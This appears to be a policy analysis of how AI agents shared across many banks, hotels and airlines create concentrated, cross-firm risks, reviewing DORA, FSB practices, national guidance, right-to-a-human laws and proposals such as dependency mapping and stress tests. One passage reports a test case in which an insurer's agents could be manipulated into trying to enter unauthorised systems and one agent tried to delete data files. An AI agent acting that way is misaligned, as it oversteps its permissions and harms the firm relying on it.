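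A developer's importance may also be hard to see because many banks use its model through a supplier. Suppose ten agent suppliers each serve five of a country's 50 banks. Each serves only 10% of the banks, so none looks critical. But if eight of them use the same developer's model, 40 banks depend on that developer. DORA's registers can include subcontractors, but mainly for critical functions, and a bank may not classify its chatbot as critical.

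Similar gaps exist for other technology. An outage disrupted services worldwide on the day the EU published its list of critical technology providers, and Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) argues that some companies left off the list could meet the criteria. Overseers might reach subcontractors by examining how designated companies subcontract, but this would cover a model developer only if a designated company subcontracts to it.

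### The Financial Stability Board's work on AI

In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported that dependence on outside AI suppliers and correlations in markets were among the hardest weaknesses to monitor. Data were scarce, AI systems were opaque, and the technology kept changing.

In 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) put more weight on security and on what individual firms should do. On 31 August, its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned the G20 countries about the effect of the most capable models on cyber risk. He asked governments to support safe releases of new models, and he asked financial firms to ensure that their critical suppliers could recover from disruption (FSB, 2026).

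On 15 October, the FSB published 12 practices for financial firms that adopt AI. One covers dependence on outside suppliers, including concentration and how a firm would keep operating if a supplier failed. The final version also added material on agents, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). In one case study, a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files.

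The practices are voluntary. The GFMA (2026), a trade association for large financial firms, supported them during the consultation but did not want regulators to turn them into prescriptive requirements. A voluntary approach suits practices a bank can carry out alone, such as testing its agents. It does little about supplier concentration, because a bank can list its own suppliers, but only an authority that collects every bank's list can find out how many banks use the same ones.

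### Official guidance on agents

Outside finance, most official guidance on agents also addresses one organisation at a time. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's risks in advance, make people accountable for it, add technical controls and help users act responsibly. Cybersecurity agencies in Australia, the United States, the UK, Canada and New Zealand recommend starting with low-risk tasks and not giving agents broad access to sensitive data. A hotel that followed this advice would lose less in a theft like the one involving Drift, but it would not learn how many other hotels used the same supplier.

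In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority published guidance in March 2026 that treats a business as responsible for its AI agent, just as it is for its employees. The authority can fine a firm up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, so an airline has a strong reason to check what its agent tells passengers about refunds. But the guidance doesn't make anyone responsible for checking that the airline's agent and a hotel's agent use the word "approved" to mean the same thing.

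The US standards body NIST comes closer to addressing failures between firms. In February 2026, it began an initiative on standards for agents, covering security, identity and the ability of different companies' agents to work together. The initiative is partly a shared safeguard, because an identity standard helps only when the firms at both ends of a connection use it. However, the standards are voluntary, and a flaw in a shared standard can spread to the firms that adopt it.

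The Australian government's study by Reid and colleagues deals with the problem most directly. It is meant to show policymakers who could act on each risk and which risks nobody is in a position to address. It deliberately makes no policy recommendations, so it gives regulators no new tasks.

### A right to reach a person

Laws that let customers speak to a person could lead firms to keep some of the staff they need in an outage. California's 15-minute rule takes effect on 1 January 2027. In December 2025, Spain passed a law that gives customers of large companies and essential services access to a person, and firms have a year to adapt. Since June 2026, EU consumers considering a financial contract online have had a right to human help if the firm uses a chatbot.

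In the earlier outage example, staff receive 3,000 cases an hour on an ordinary day and can handle 3,600. Suppose a new right leads a tenth of the 7,000 customers whom agents normally help to ask for a person. Staff then receive 3,700 cases an hour. If firms keep the same 20% margin, they need enough staff for 4,440. After a three-hour outage, the queue and the time to clear it would be

3 × (10,000 − 4,440) = 16,680 people

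16,680 ÷ (4,440 − 3,700) ≈ 23 hours

Without the right, the queue took 32 hours to clear, so the law would help, but only because firms kept their margin. If they kept the original 600 spare cases an hour, capacity would be 4,300 cases an hour and the queue would take about 29 hours to clear.

Laws on waiting times can also miss outages if they measure performance over a whole year. If a law requires firms to answer 95% of the year's calls on time, and calls arrive evenly, a firm could answer every call late for 18 days and still comply. To protect service during outages, a rule would have to set a standard for those days or require firms to show that they have tested their fallback.

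These rights could also create a new surge in requests for human staff. A customer's own AI agent can wait on hold indefinitely and ask again, whereas a person may give up after ten minutes. If thousands of these agents ask for a person after a storm, passengers who phone for themselves will wait longer.

### Four proposals and their costs

Regulators could first map which firms depend on which models, suppliers and data centres. Asking every firm would be expensive and often useless, because a hotel, for example, may not know which model its agent uses. Asking the agent suppliers would cost less, and they would know the answers. If 10,000 hotels each spent 20 hours on the task at $50 an hour, the total cost would be $10 million, compared with $1 million if 50 suppliers each spent 200 hours at $100 an hour.

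Like disclosure by suppliers, such a map could help attackers and increase concentration. Regulators could keep the details confidential and publish only aggregate figures, such as the share of hotels that rely on each model, but the database would still need strong protection.

Regulators could use the map in stress tests. The Treasury Committee recommended AI-specific stress tests for finance by the end of 2026. Reed and colleagues explain that existing tests may not be enough because financial regulators designed their tools for human failures, not for failures that arise when agents interact.

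A useful test would add up every firm's plans. In the earlier example with two model providers, the firms' plans to switch would together need five times the second provider's spare capacity. A regulator would discover this without switching anything off. Such a test would work less well for correlated errors, because nobody knows which unusual case or false signal to include.

Mandatory incident reports would show which failures happen, and EU law already requires some. Data protection law gives firms 72 hours to report most breaches of personal data, and the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity requires cloud providers and some other digital companies to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. These rules are better suited to thefts and outages than to errors such as agents wrongly refusing 5,000 refunds.

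Having to report problems can also discourage firms from looking for them. Reed and colleagues warn that a firm that monitors carefully produces evidence against itself, while one that monitors little can plausibly claim ignorance. A regulator could reduce this effect by not using prompt reports as grounds for penalties. Reed and colleagues also doubt that one agent's breach shows much about what similar agents will do next. That is a good reason to collect many small reports, as in the shared database proposed for insurers, rather than study a few large ones.

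The most demanding proposal is to designate critical suppliers outside finance. A supplier to hospitals or energy companies could then face duties like those of a bank's cloud provider. The case for designation is much weaker for hotels, where most failures are inconvenient and reversible. Finance also already had a regulator with experience of overseeing technology suppliers, which many other sectors lack.

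Designation could strengthen the largest suppliers. If compliance costs $1 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a supplier with revenue of $1 billion and 10% for one with $10 million. Exempting small suppliers solves this but may also exempt a company that serves half the hotels in a region. Clients may also treat designation as a mark of quality, although the FCA stresses that it is not the same as authorisation.

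Industry's objection to premature rules is strongest where a rule would prescribe how agents work. For example, a required message format could be obsolete before most firms need one. Similarly, the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations is already under review because developers have found ways to build capable models with less computation.

This objection applies much less to collecting data. Requiring larger suppliers to report their models, main data centres and number of clients would not restrict how anyone builds an agent, and regulators could drop the requirement if it proved useless. The reports would also provide the evidence needed to decide whether stress tests or designations outside finance are worth their cost.

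### Failures that no regulator watches

Under existing rules, regulators oversee individual models, platforms, suppliers or firms. The largest gaps involve harm that people can see only by comparing several firms.

| Route to many firms | Closest existing oversight | What no regulator routinely tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of a shared model or data centre | Financial resilience rules and incident reports from cloud providers | Dependence on each model outside finance |
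| Theft from an agent supplier | Data protection and cybersecurity rules | How many clients' tokens each supplier holds |
| The same mistake at many firms | Consumer and discrimination law, usually one firm at a time | Whether different firms refuse the same customers |
| A faulty hand-off between firms | Consumer law and contracts | Losses where each firm's own record looks correct |
| Simultaneous action by customers' agents | Bank supervision and trading halts | Surges of claims, bookings and cancellations across ordinary firms |

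Regulators would probably hear about a large outage or theft within days, even if they could not predict which firms it would affect. Shared mistakes and faulty hand-offs could continue for months. If the airline, the hotel and the card issuer all reject the passenger whose surname has four words, the passenger might complain to an aviation authority, a consumer agency and a financial ombudsman. Each would receive one complaint about one firm.
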